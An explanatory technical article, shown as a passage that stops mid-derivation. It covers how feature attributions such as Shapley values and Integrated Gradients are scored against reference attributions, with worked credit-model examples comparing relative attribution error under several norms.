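# Measuring feature attributions against a reference: relative attribution error and other metrics

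## Feature attributions and what it means to score one against another

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its input features, which are usually pixels for an image and tokens (words or word fragments) for a text. It gives each feature a number, which is positive if the feature raised the model's score, negative if it lowered the score, and near zero if it made little difference. The score is the output being explained, usually the probability of one class or the logit, the raw value from which the model computes that probability.

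Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give a typical use. A standard image classifier reported a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The attribution for "cow" fell on the one black sheep, which suggested that the model recognised only white sheep and confused the black one with a cow. Attributions might also help lenders meet a legal duty. US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a bank's proposal to pick those reasons from an attribution of its credit model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish feature attribution from two closely related methods, data attribution, which credits examples in the training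 set, and component attribution, which credits internal parts of the model, such as neurons.

Different methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction. If there is good reason to trust one attribution, it can serve as a reference, and another attribution's distance from it measures that attribution's error. How useful this measure is depends on why the reference is trusted and how distance is defined.

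### The baseline and two definitions

A feature's contribution is always relative to something. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. They suggest a black image for object recognition, and they advise checking that the model's score on the baseline is close to zero, because the attribution then divides the score itself among the features. Other common baselines are a blurred image, the average of the data, or random draws from the training set. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that with a black baseline, black pixels will not show up as important, even where the object in the picture is black.

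In what follows x is the input, x′ the baseline, f the model's score and d the number of features.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as a common standard for a whole class of attribution methods. Let v(S) be the model's score when the features in the set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

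φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The intuition: switch the features on one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the score at the moment feature i comes on. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the features in S come on before i. Lundberg and Lee themselves treat absence differently. Their v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, with no fixed baseline input, and this generally leads to different numbers.

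Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, works with slopes:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in feature i by the slope of the score with respect to that feature, and it adds up these products to get the feature's attribution. An example from the same paper shows why the slope at the input alone is not enough. A model has one feature, x, and its score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the local slope gives the feature no credit, although nothing else could have raised the score. Integrated Gradients assigns the feature 1 because its path includes the section where the score rises.

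Both definitions satisfy completeness. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's score on the input and its score on the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) makes this point for path methods, the family that includes Integrated Gradients. The baseline determines the total to be explained. Changing the path between the same two endpoints can only move credit from some features to others, so the changes always sum to zero. If the model just adds up separate effects of its features, every path gives the same attributions. Paths disagree because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

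*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give (½, ½), because the output stays at 0 unless both features change. With the baseline (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from its baseline value.

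Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). The Shapley value is (½, ½), because whichever feature is switched on last produces the whole increase. Both answers are complete and correct by their own definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) call a preference between them "somewhat subjective", and axioms have not settled the matter as cleanly as they hoped. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they offer their own characterisations based on several different sets of axioms.

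The distance between (1, 0) and (½, ½) is large, but it does not measure error, because the two attributions are answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that comparisons of attributions should hold constant the baseline, the path and the treatment of absent features. Otherwise, the gap reflects those choices rather than the model.

### Reference, estimate and oracle

A definition and a baseline together determine one exact attribution, the oracle o, even though often nobody can compute it. An exact Shapley value needs the model's score on all 2^d subsets of the d features, which Sarpong and Commey describe as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. Integrated Gradients needs far less computation, 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to its inventors, but its sum over finitely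 many steps only approximates the integral.

The estimate, e, is the attribution under test, and the reference attribution, r, is the one it is scored against. In the best case, the model is small or simple enough to calculate o exactly, so r equals o. In other cases, r is itself an approximation that its users have reason to think is better than e. The distance from e to r is then informative about the distance from e to o only if r is close to o.

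A reference checkpoint is one such stand-in. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training, and a reference checkpoint is a well-trained one whose attribution is used in place of an oracle that nobody can compute. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use one in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* and state that the comparison measures agreement with the reference model, not error against the unknown ideal.

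Here, "baseline" always means an input state, and "reference" always means a trusted attribution or the checkpoint behind it. Many papers instead use "reference" for the baseline. Kavak and Wachinger write of a "reference image" and Erion and colleagues of a "reference sample". Lundberg and Lee, describing an older method called DeepLIFT, write of a "reference input" and denote it r. Sarpong and Commey treat "baseline" and "reference" as synonyms. The paper on transport geodesics uses "reference" in both senses, with a "reference state" at the start of each path and a "reference checkpoint" for the comparison.

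### Three norms and a running example

A norm turns a vector into a single number for its size. Three of them matter for attributions:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values: ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |v_d|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²).
- The maximum norm is the largest absolute value: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.

The L1 norm weights every unit of credit equally, whichever entry it is in. The L2 norm squares the entries, so it is more sensitive to a few large ones than to many small ones. The maximum norm depends only on the largest entry.

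Suppose a credit model uses four features, which are income, existing debt, years in the current job, and savings. For one applicant, the reference attribution is r = (4, −2, 2, 1), meaning that income raised the score by 4 points, debt lowered it by 2, years in the job added 2, and savings added 1. The L1 norm of r is 9, its L2 norm is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, and its maximum norm is 4. Its sum is also 5, which by completeness is the applicant's score minus the baseline score. The sum matches the L2 norm only by coincidence, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum but not in a norm.

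Six estimates of r go wrong in different ways:

| Attribution | Income | Debt | Years in job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| A = 1.2r | 4.8 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| C = −r | −4 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| D = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E = 2r | 8 | −4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| F | 4 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 5 |

Estimate A has the right pattern, but every number is 20% too large. E has the same pattern with every number doubled. Either is good enough for someone who only wants to know which features mattered most, but someone who wants to know how many points the debt took off gets 2.4 or 4 instead of 2. B swaps the values for income and years in the job, so the applicant would wrongly conclude that a steady job, rather than income, was the main point in their favour. C has the right sizes but the wrong signs, so debt appears to have helped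 and everything else to have hurt. D gives every feature zero, which is what the local slope returns where the model is flat. F is almost correct, but it shifts 0.6 points from years in the job to savings, which is enough to put savings ahead.

Four of the six attributions, A, C, D and E, fail the completeness check because their totals differ from 5. This check requires running the model only on the input and the baseline, with no reference. B and F pass because their errors only move credit between features without changing the total, so r is needed to detect them.

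The vectors also need to be compared entry by entry. B contains the same four numbers as r in another order, and C contains them with the signs flipped, so both have the same L1, L2 and maximum norms as r, and comparing these norms would not distinguish them from r. The norm of the difference, ‖e − r‖, is more useful because it is zero only when the two attributions agree on every feature. Relative attribution error divides it by the norm of r.

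### Agreement with a reference and faithfulness to the model

Computing the distance between e and r requires only the two vectors, not the model. Faithfulness, in the definition that Shanklin and colleagues adopt, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. If r misdescribes the model, an estimate that matches r perfectly misdescribes it too, and a faithful estimate will score worse.

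The best-known tests of faithfulness need no reference. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the experimenter replaces the image's pixels with a constant value, starting with those that the attribution ranks highest, and tracks the model's probability for the class. A sharp early drop, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a good attribution. The insertion test instead adds pixels to a blurred copy of the image, and a fast rise indicates a good attribution. The formulas in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) show that these tests use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features, so r, A and E would tie. The result also depends on the replacement value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, with an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs,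 and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. They also proved that the problem arises even for a linear model, where replacing features with zero favours Integrated Gradients and some other methods, while adding uniform noise favours methods based on the local slope.

Reference-free tests can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues compare three of them. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the score change an attribution predicts for a perturbed input and the actual change. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when only those features are missing. For every pair of these tests, they show that there are cases where the two give better scores to opposite explanations of the same output.

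A reference removes some of this ambiguity, and benchmark designers use one when they have it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand so that they would know how each one works. When that knowledge gives a correct value for every feature, their default metric is the mean squared error against those values. For a network that computes an arbitrary logical formula, they have no such values and use infidelity instead.

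## Where reference attributions come from

A numerical reference gives the sign and size of each feature's attribution, while a mask only marks the relevant features. Researchers get these numbers from a formula, an exhaustive calculation, a long sampling run or a direct experiment on the model.

### A formula for the answer

Some models are so simple that their attributions follow from algebra. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on transport geodesics, use the function

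f(x) = sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) + … + sin(x₁₀)

with a baseline of zero for every feature. The slope of f with respect to xᵢ is cos(xᵢ), which does not depend on the other nine features. Adding up that slope from 0 to xᵢ gives sin(xᵢ) − sin(0) = sin(xᵢ), whatever the other features do along the way. The Shapley value is also sin(xᵢ), because switching on feature i adds the same amount in every order. The reference therefore equals the oracle.

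Zhang and colleagues drew 50,000 test inputs, each with ten features sampled independently and uniformly between −π and π. They approximated the Integrated Gradients integral with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, using both the left Riemann rule, which takes the gradient at the start of each step, and the midpoint rule, which takes it halfway through. The error fell as the number of steps rose, with a convergence slope of −0.9967 for left Riemann and −2.0004 for midpoint, close to the −1 and −2 that theory predicts. Doubling the steps halves the error at a slope of −1 and quarters it at −2.

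In one example, a feature has the value π/2 and its correct contribution is 1. The left Riemann rule gives 1.076 with ten steps and 1.039 with twenty, while the midpoint rule gives 1.0010 and 1.0003.

A result like this makes it nearly certain that the code computes the integral correctly. It does not test how the method handles interactions between features, because the sine function has none. It also cannot show whether a path is a good choice, because every path gives the same answer for an additive model. Zhang and colleagues therefore present it as a check on the estimator, not on their transport method.

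Linear models are an even easier test. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) prove that four methods, including Integrated Gradients and the local slope times the input, all produce exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline. Such a model therefore can't be used to distinguish between the four. The local slope times the input does fail the sine test, because the slope is zero at π/2 and the method gives the feature 0 instead of 1.

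### Exact computation

For a model with interactions, the direct way to compute an exact Shapley value is to run the model on every subset of the features. Ancona and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features (age, sex and 16 voice measurements). Each test case required 2¹⁸ = 262,144 runs of the network, and they did this for 100 cases.

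Some models have a structure that allows exact attributions to be computed without going through all the subsets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists several types with efficient exact algorithms, including linear models, Gaussian processes, graph neural networks, decision trees, and tree ensembles. A decision tree has a limited number of leaves, so an algorithm such as TreeSHAP can add up the effect of each leaf.

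*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the tree calculation as exact only "for a specific form of value function", meaning one particular definition of v(S). One variant of TreeSHAP is meant to fill in absent features with values that fit the present ones, but Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *shapr*, a paper on software for Shapley values, that its estimates are often severely biased. Attributions that are exact for the definition the algorithm uses can therefore be wrong for the one its users have in mind.

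Even when a reference enumerates every subset of features, the value of each subset may be estimated by sampling. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, study attributions that divide up a model's predictive performance over a whole population. In their simulations with ten features, they enumerate all 1,024 subsets but estimate each subset's value from 50,000 simulated observations, with 500 random draws to fill in the absent features. They rightly call the result a high-precision approximation. For real air-quality data, also with ten features, they compute the reference from 2,000 observations and only 300 randomly sampled subsets. This second reference deserves much less trust than the first, although they treat both as the truth.

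*QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a fast Shapley algorithm, uses the completeness check when a model is too large for any outside reference. An exact algorithm passes this check up to rounding error, but estimates B and F in the credit example also pass, because their totals are right even though they credit the wrong features.

### Sampling until convergence

When there are hundreds of features and no convenient structure, researchers usually switch the features on in many random orders and average the results. Ancona and colleagues did this for 50 DNA sequences of 200 letters each, with about 800,000 iterations per sequence. For 50 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, they report 6 million evaluations over about four hours. They ran the sampler "until convergence" and call the result faithful because the sampler is unbiased. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*,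 Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) use similar wording for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression on sampled subsets. They justify it by citing earlier work that showed KernelSHAP reaches the true values with enough samples.

Neither argument establishes how close a particular run came to the exact attributions. An unbiased sampler is right on average, but any one run can be off. The typical error of independent samples also falls only with the square root of their number, as Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. A claim of convergence needs a stopping rule that specifies which quantity must stabilize, within what tolerance, and over how many further samples.

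Completeness can't serve as that rule, because the attributions from any single order already add up to the whole change in the score. For f = x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), a single random order in which x₁ is switched on first gives the attribution (0, 1). This sums to 1, as completeness requires, but the exact Shapley value is (½, ½). KernelSHAP's estimates also satisfy completeness, because the method imposes the correct sum as a constraint. A more informative check is to run the sampler twice with different random seeds and compare the two results feature by feature.

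Alkhatib and colleagues plot the agreement between their own model and the reference, KernelSHAP, as KernelSHAP draws more samples. The agreement is poor at first and then improves. If they had stopped sampling early, they would have counted noise in the reference as an error of their model.

### Leaving one feature out

Leave-one-out is a direct intervention. The experimenter removes one feature and records how far the score falls:

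LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

Leave-one-out takes one run per feature plus one for the intact input, and no sampling. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) uses it as the reference for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that needs less computation. LRP passes the model's output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it.

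Transformers, the networks behind current language models, make this division difficult. Their attention layers multiply value vectors, which carry information from each token, by attention weights, which set how much each token counts, and both depend on the input. One version of LRP, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally between weights and values and passes the weights' half back through the softmax, the function that produces the weights. Another version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the credit through the values.

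You et al. compared the two on BERT, an older 12-layer language model, which they trained further to classify film reviews. For the reference, they masked one token at a time and measured the change in the logit. The scores are average correlations with this leave-one-out reference, and the last column comes from a deletion test described below.

| Method | Correlation, short reviews (SST) | Correlation, long reviews (IMDB) | Deletion gap, SST / IMDB |
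|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 / 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax step is a major source of error in AttnLRP. Switching individual layers to the CP-LRP rule helped most in the middle and later layers. The evidence comes mainly from the short reviews, since the two versions perform almost equally on the long ones.

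The last column gives reason to doubt the reference, leave-one-out, because it does worse on the deletion test than the LRP estimates measured against it. You et al. ran the test twice, once starting with the least important tokens and once with the most important, and a larger gap between the two curves means a better ranking. Leave-one-out's gap is slightly smaller than that of both versions of LRP on short reviews, and less than half as large on long reviews.

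Leave-one-out removes each feature only while all the others are present, so it can overcount the effects of features that interact. You et al. consider f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Setting any one feature to zero brings the output to zero, so leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24), which adds up to three times the output. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, both give (8, 8, 8). Leave-one-out can also undercount redundant features. If a review contains two words that are each enough to make it positive, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. Long reviews probably contain more such repetition. Masking a token may also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, as You et al. acknowledge.

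For the same product, leave-one-out gives the same attributions whether the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ or x₁(x₂x₃). The equal-split rule for multiplication in LRP gives (6, 6, 12) for the first order and (12, 6, 6) for the second, even though the function is identical. Leave-one-out measures exactly the effect of one specific removal, so it is the right reference for someone who wants to know that effect.

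### Exact answers to a different question

Integrated Gradients has almost no correlation with leave-one-out on BERT, but this does not prove its calculation is faulty. It adds up changes in the score along a path from the baseline to the input, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one feature from the full input. Even an exact reference depends on the choice of baseline, output and rule for absent features. If an estimate differs from the reference in any of these choices, the distance between their attributions reflects both estimation error and the difference in definition.

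A change of baseline is easy to spot, and the product x₁x₂ has already shown its effect. The rule for absent features is easier to overlook. Instead of a single baseline input, many Shapley methods average the model's output over plausible values of the absent features. There are two common ways to do this:

- The *interventional* rule, which many papers call marginal, draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones.
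- The *conditional* rule draws them from cases in which the present features have the same values as in the input.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree only when the features are independent. Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee, whose paper made Shapley values popular in machine learning, defined v(S) by the conditional rule but proposed an estimation method that follows the interventional one.

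Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores savings, so that its score is 10 × income. Both features are in standard deviations from the average, and they follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, and so gets a score of 10, while the average score is 0. People with the applicant's level of savings have, on average, incomes 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. This gives the following values of v(S):

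| Features present | Interventional rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
| Savings only | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With two features, the Shapley value of each is the average of what it adds over the two possible orders. Under the interventional rule, income adds 10 whether it comes first or second, and savings adds nothing, so the attribution is (10, 0). Under the conditional rule, income adds 10 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages to 6. Savings adds 8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 4, so the attribution is (6, 4).

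Both are exact, and both add up to 10. If a perfect interventional estimate is scored against the conditional reference, the difference is (4, −4), with an L2 norm of 5.66. The norm of the reference is 7.21, so the relative attribution error is 0.78. Scoring a perfect conditional estimate against the interventional reference gives 0.57. An estimate of (8, 2) is correct under neither rule, but its error against the conditional reference is 0.39, so a bug that moved credit from income to savings would look like an improvement.

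Attributions also depend on which model output is explained. Zhang and colleagues explain the logit because probabilities saturate, so that near 1 even strong further evidence hardly changes them. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* that explanations of classifiers typically concern the probability. If a model's logit is 0 at the baseline and two features add 6 and 3 to it, their Shapley values are 6 and 3 for the logit, but about 0.27 and 0.23 for the probability, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9999. Rescaling does not reconcile the two results, since the first feature gets 67% of the credit for the logit and 54% for the probability. Leave-one-out on the probability gives 0.047 and 0.002, a ratio of about 20 to 1.

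### Whether any definition is the ground truth

Several theorems seem to single out one correct attribution. Ancona and colleagues show that the Shapley value is the only method with five properties: completeness, zero credit for features the model does not depend on, equal credit for interchangeable features, linearity and continuity. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for path methods. Given their axioms and a technical condition, each path allows only one way to divide the score among the features. This is a serious argument for treating such an attribution as the standard, because any other rule lacks a property that most people would want.

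However, both results depend on the most contested choice, which is how to define a feature's absence. Ancona and colleagues assume a baseline of zero. Zhang and colleagues assume a path, and they observe that the model alone does not determine v(S). The theorems establish how to divide the credit only after that choice is made, and researchers take two positions on how to make it.

Zhao and colleagues defend the conditional rule with an example of two features that carry the same information, such as a price in two currencies, where x₁ is always 2x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then make identical predictions. At the input (2, 1), both predict 21. With averages of zero, the interventional rule gives (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second. The conditional rule gives (10.5, 10.5) for both. If the aim is to learn about the world, such as finding risk factors for a disease,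 it should not matter which of two equivalent formulas training produced. Jullum and colleagues add that the interventional rule runs the model on implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical relevance.

The lending example supports the interventional rule. The model never uses savings, yet the conditional rule assigns savings 40% of the credit. A lender that gave an applicant this explanation would misdescribe its own model. The conditional rule also requires a distribution that nobody knows exactly. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model that computes 10x₂ and ignores x₁, where the two features are independent. Among 100 observations, one outlier has the values (5, 1). To estimate what x₁ = 5 implies, a simple method looks up all the observations with that value and finds only the outlier. It then assigns 5 of the 10 points to x₁, which should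 get none. Smoother methods reduce this problem but add their own assumptions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the dispute as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data".

Others doubt that there is a single right answer. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Li and colleagues regard the choice of absence rule as open and dependent on context. According to *Null importance* (2026), even the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the choice of v(S), and a zero can also result from positive and negative contributions that cancel out. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that, with strongly correlated features, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That result depends on equally good models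 ranking the features differently, so it is a stronger argument against reading an attribution as a fact about the world than against using one as a reference for a single fixed model.

Error can be measured even though, as the sceptics say, a model does not come with one true attribution. There is good reason to choose the interventional rule for explaining a particular decision and the conditional rule for studying what the features reveal about the outcome. Once the rule, model, input and output are fixed, there is an exact answer against which to measure an estimate's error. The experiments in *QuadraSHAP* follow this approach by giving all the algorithms in a benchmark the same fitted model, inputs and definition of v(S), so that only their accuracy and use of computing resources are left to compare.

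## Relative attribution error and the choice of norm

Once an estimate and a reference answer the same question, the gap between them still has to become a number. Relative attribution error (RAE) measures that gap with the L2 norm:

RAE = ‖e − r‖₂ / (‖r‖₂ + ε)

Zhang and colleagues use this formula in their paper on transport geodesics, with ε = 10⁻¹². The constant prevents division by zero when the reference is zero for every feature. In the credit example, where ‖r‖₂ is 5, it makes no visible difference.

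Estimate A, which is 20% too large throughout, differs from r by (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The L2 norm of that difference is 1, so the RAE is 1/5 = 0.2. Estimate B, which swaps the values for income and years in the job, differs from r by (−2, 0, 2, 0). The L2 norm of that difference is 2.83, so the RAE is 2.83/5 = 0.566.

### Why divide by the reference

*Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) adds up the absolute differences from the exact Shapley values without dividing by the size of the reference. By that measure A is off by 1.8 points, but the figure would be 18 if the lender expressed its scores in tenths of a point. An error of 1.8 points is also much more serious for an applicant whose contributions add up to 2 in absolute value than for one whose contributions add up to 9. Dividing removes the units and makes the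 two applicants' errors comparable. An absolute error is still the better choice for someone with a fixed tolerance, such as a lender who wants every stated contribution to be right to within half a point.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) gives a more technical reason for dividing. It studies data attribution, where the Shapley value splits credit among datasets. As the number of datasets I grows, each one's value typically shrinks in proportion to log I / I, so an estimation error that tends to zero may still be large relative to the value. Suppose the value is exactly log I / I, with natural logarithms, and the error is 1/√I. With 100 datasets, the error is 0.1 and the value is 0.046, so the relative error is 2.2. With 10,000 datasets, the error falls to 0.01, but the value falls to 0.0009, so the relative error rises to almost 11. Something similar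 can happen with images, where a finer grid of pixels splits the same total into smaller shares.

### Other versions of the formula

Four other versions are in use or suggest themselves. Without ε, they are:

- the squared form, ‖e − r‖₂² / ‖r‖₂²
- the L1 form, which is the summed absolute error over the summed absolute reference, Σ|eᵢ − rᵢ| / Σ|rᵢ|
- the maximum-norm form, max|eᵢ − rᵢ| / max|rᵢ|
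- feature-by-feature relative error, |eᵢ − rᵢ| / |rᵢ|, which gives one number per feature and leaves the user to take the average or the worst.

The six estimates from the credit example score as follows:

| Estimate | RAE | Squared | L1 | Maximum norm | Average over features | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20% too large) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B (two values swapped) | 0.566 | 0.32 | 0.444 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
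| C (signs reversed) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D (all zero) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E (doubled) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F (0.6 points moved) | 0.17 | 0.029 | 0.133 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.60 |

The choice of norm matters only for B and F, because for A, C, D and E the error is an exact multiple of r. F scores better than A under all three norms but worse on the feature-by-feature measures, because an error of 0.6 points is small relative to the whole attribution but large relative to the 1 point that savings contributed.

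The different norms give fairly similar errors with four features, but may not with thousands. Take an image of 10,000 pixels whose reference gives 1 to each of 100 pixels and 0 to the rest. An estimate that is too high by 0.01 at every pixel has a relative L1 error of 1, an RAE of 0.1 and a relative maximum-norm error of 0.01. An estimate that is off by 10 at one pixel and correct everywhere else has a relative L1 error of 0.1, an RAE of 1 and a relative maximum-norm error of 10. The second estimate is better by the L1 measure, while the first is better by the other two. A threshold such as "below 10%" therefore means little unless the norm is known.

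The L1 form is the easiest to explain. If an estimate passes the completeness check, its excesses and shortfalls cancel, so half of the L1 distance is the amount of credit assigned to the wrong features. This amount is 2 points for B and 0.6 for F. The L2 norm is sensitive to large individual errors, so it suits a user who can tolerate many small errors across an image but not a false bright spot.

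The maximum norm is the natural choice for guarantees. *QuadraSHAP* lets the user set an absolute error tolerance for every feature, which limits the maximum norm of e − r. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, any two features whose exact contributions differ by more than 0.2 points are guaranteed to be ranked in the right order. The guarantee covers error from the algorithm's numerical integration, but not rounding or the sampling error from using a finite set of background data in place of a whole population.

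### The squared form and Leverage SHAP

Squared errors look much smaller than unsquared ones. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduce Leverage SHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that samples small, medium and large subsets of features equally often. They tested it on eight datasets, with models built from decision trees so that TreeSHAP could compute exact Shapley values as the reference. Their main metric is the squared form of the relative error, which they chose because they considered it "more interpretable" than the quantity their algorithm minimises.

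On the California housing data, with ten model runs per feature, plain KernelSHAP had an average squared error of 0.03. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so the typical distance from the reference was closer to 17% of its size than to 3%, about the same as for estimate F. This root is an upper limit on the average RAE, because squaring gives extra weight to the worst runs. The median is not affected, so KernelSHAP's median squared error of 0.0177 converts directly to a median RAE of 0.13. Leverage SHAP's average squared error on the same data was 0.000249, which is 120 times smaller than KernelSHAP's, while its square root is 11 times smaller.

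The headline result also shrinks when error is measured as distance instead of squared distance. Leverage SHAP's squared error was on average 50% of that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software library, which corresponds to a cut of about 29% in distance. On one health dataset, NHANES, with ten runs per feature, the ratio of squared errors was 0.708, which corresponds to a cut of about 16%. Leverage SHAP is still clearly the better algorithm by either measure.

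Squared error is a good fit for Leverage SHAP because the method fits its attributions by least squares, and the theory of least squares yields bounds on squared error. Musco and Witter prove that, with high probability, the relative squared error is at most ηγ. Here γ measures how badly even the exact Shapley values, added up, fit the model's scores on subsets of features, so it is zero for an additive model. The other factor, η, is an accuracy setting. Beyond a minimum that does not depend on η, the number of model runs grows in proportion to 1/η. Halving the RAE means dividing η by four, which takes roughly four times as many runs.

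The squared form remains common. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) reports it on a logarithmic scale, for tasks whose inputs range from 30 medical features to the regions of an image. A tenfold difference in squared error on such a chart is a difference of about 3.2 times in distance. Readers can take the square root to get the distance, if the paper says which form it used.

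### Why feature-by-feature accuracy is too much to ask

A user who reads individual contributions would ideally want each one to be accurate to within, say, a factor of two. No efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee this for general models, because Musco and Witter show that the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

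The argument uses two models. The first scores zero on every subset of features, and the second scores zero on all but one secret subset S. All Shapley values are zero for the first model, while the features in S have non-zero values for the second. An estimate within a constant factor of the truth must be zero exactly when the truth is zero, so an algorithm that guaranteed such estimates could determine whether S exists. If the algorithm can only run the model, it may have to try nearly all 2^d subsets to do so.

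The same pair of models rules out any fixed guarantee on RAE, because a relative bound allows no error when the reference is zero. The bound for Leverage SHAP still holds because it includes γ. If the secret subset holds about half the features, γ grows exponentially with the number of features, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Such models are extreme, and on the eight real datasets the errors were small.

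Feature-by-feature error also has a more common weakness, which is that it can be large even when the estimate is off by a trivial amount. If savings had contributed 0.01 points and the estimate were 0.03, the error would be 200%, though a difference of 0.02 points wouldn't matter to anyone deciding on a loan.

### Size and direction

RAE combines two different faults, a wrong overall size and a wrong pattern. Let s = ‖e‖₂ / ‖r‖₂ be the relative size of the estimate, and let θ be the angle between the two vectors. The angle is 0° when they have identical proportions, 90° when they are unrelated and 180° when every sign is reversed. Expanding the squared distance gives

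‖e − r‖₂² = ‖e‖₂² − 2‖e‖₂‖r‖₂ cos θ + ‖r‖₂²

Dividing by ‖r‖₂² and leaving out ε gives

RAE² = s² − 2s cos θ + 1

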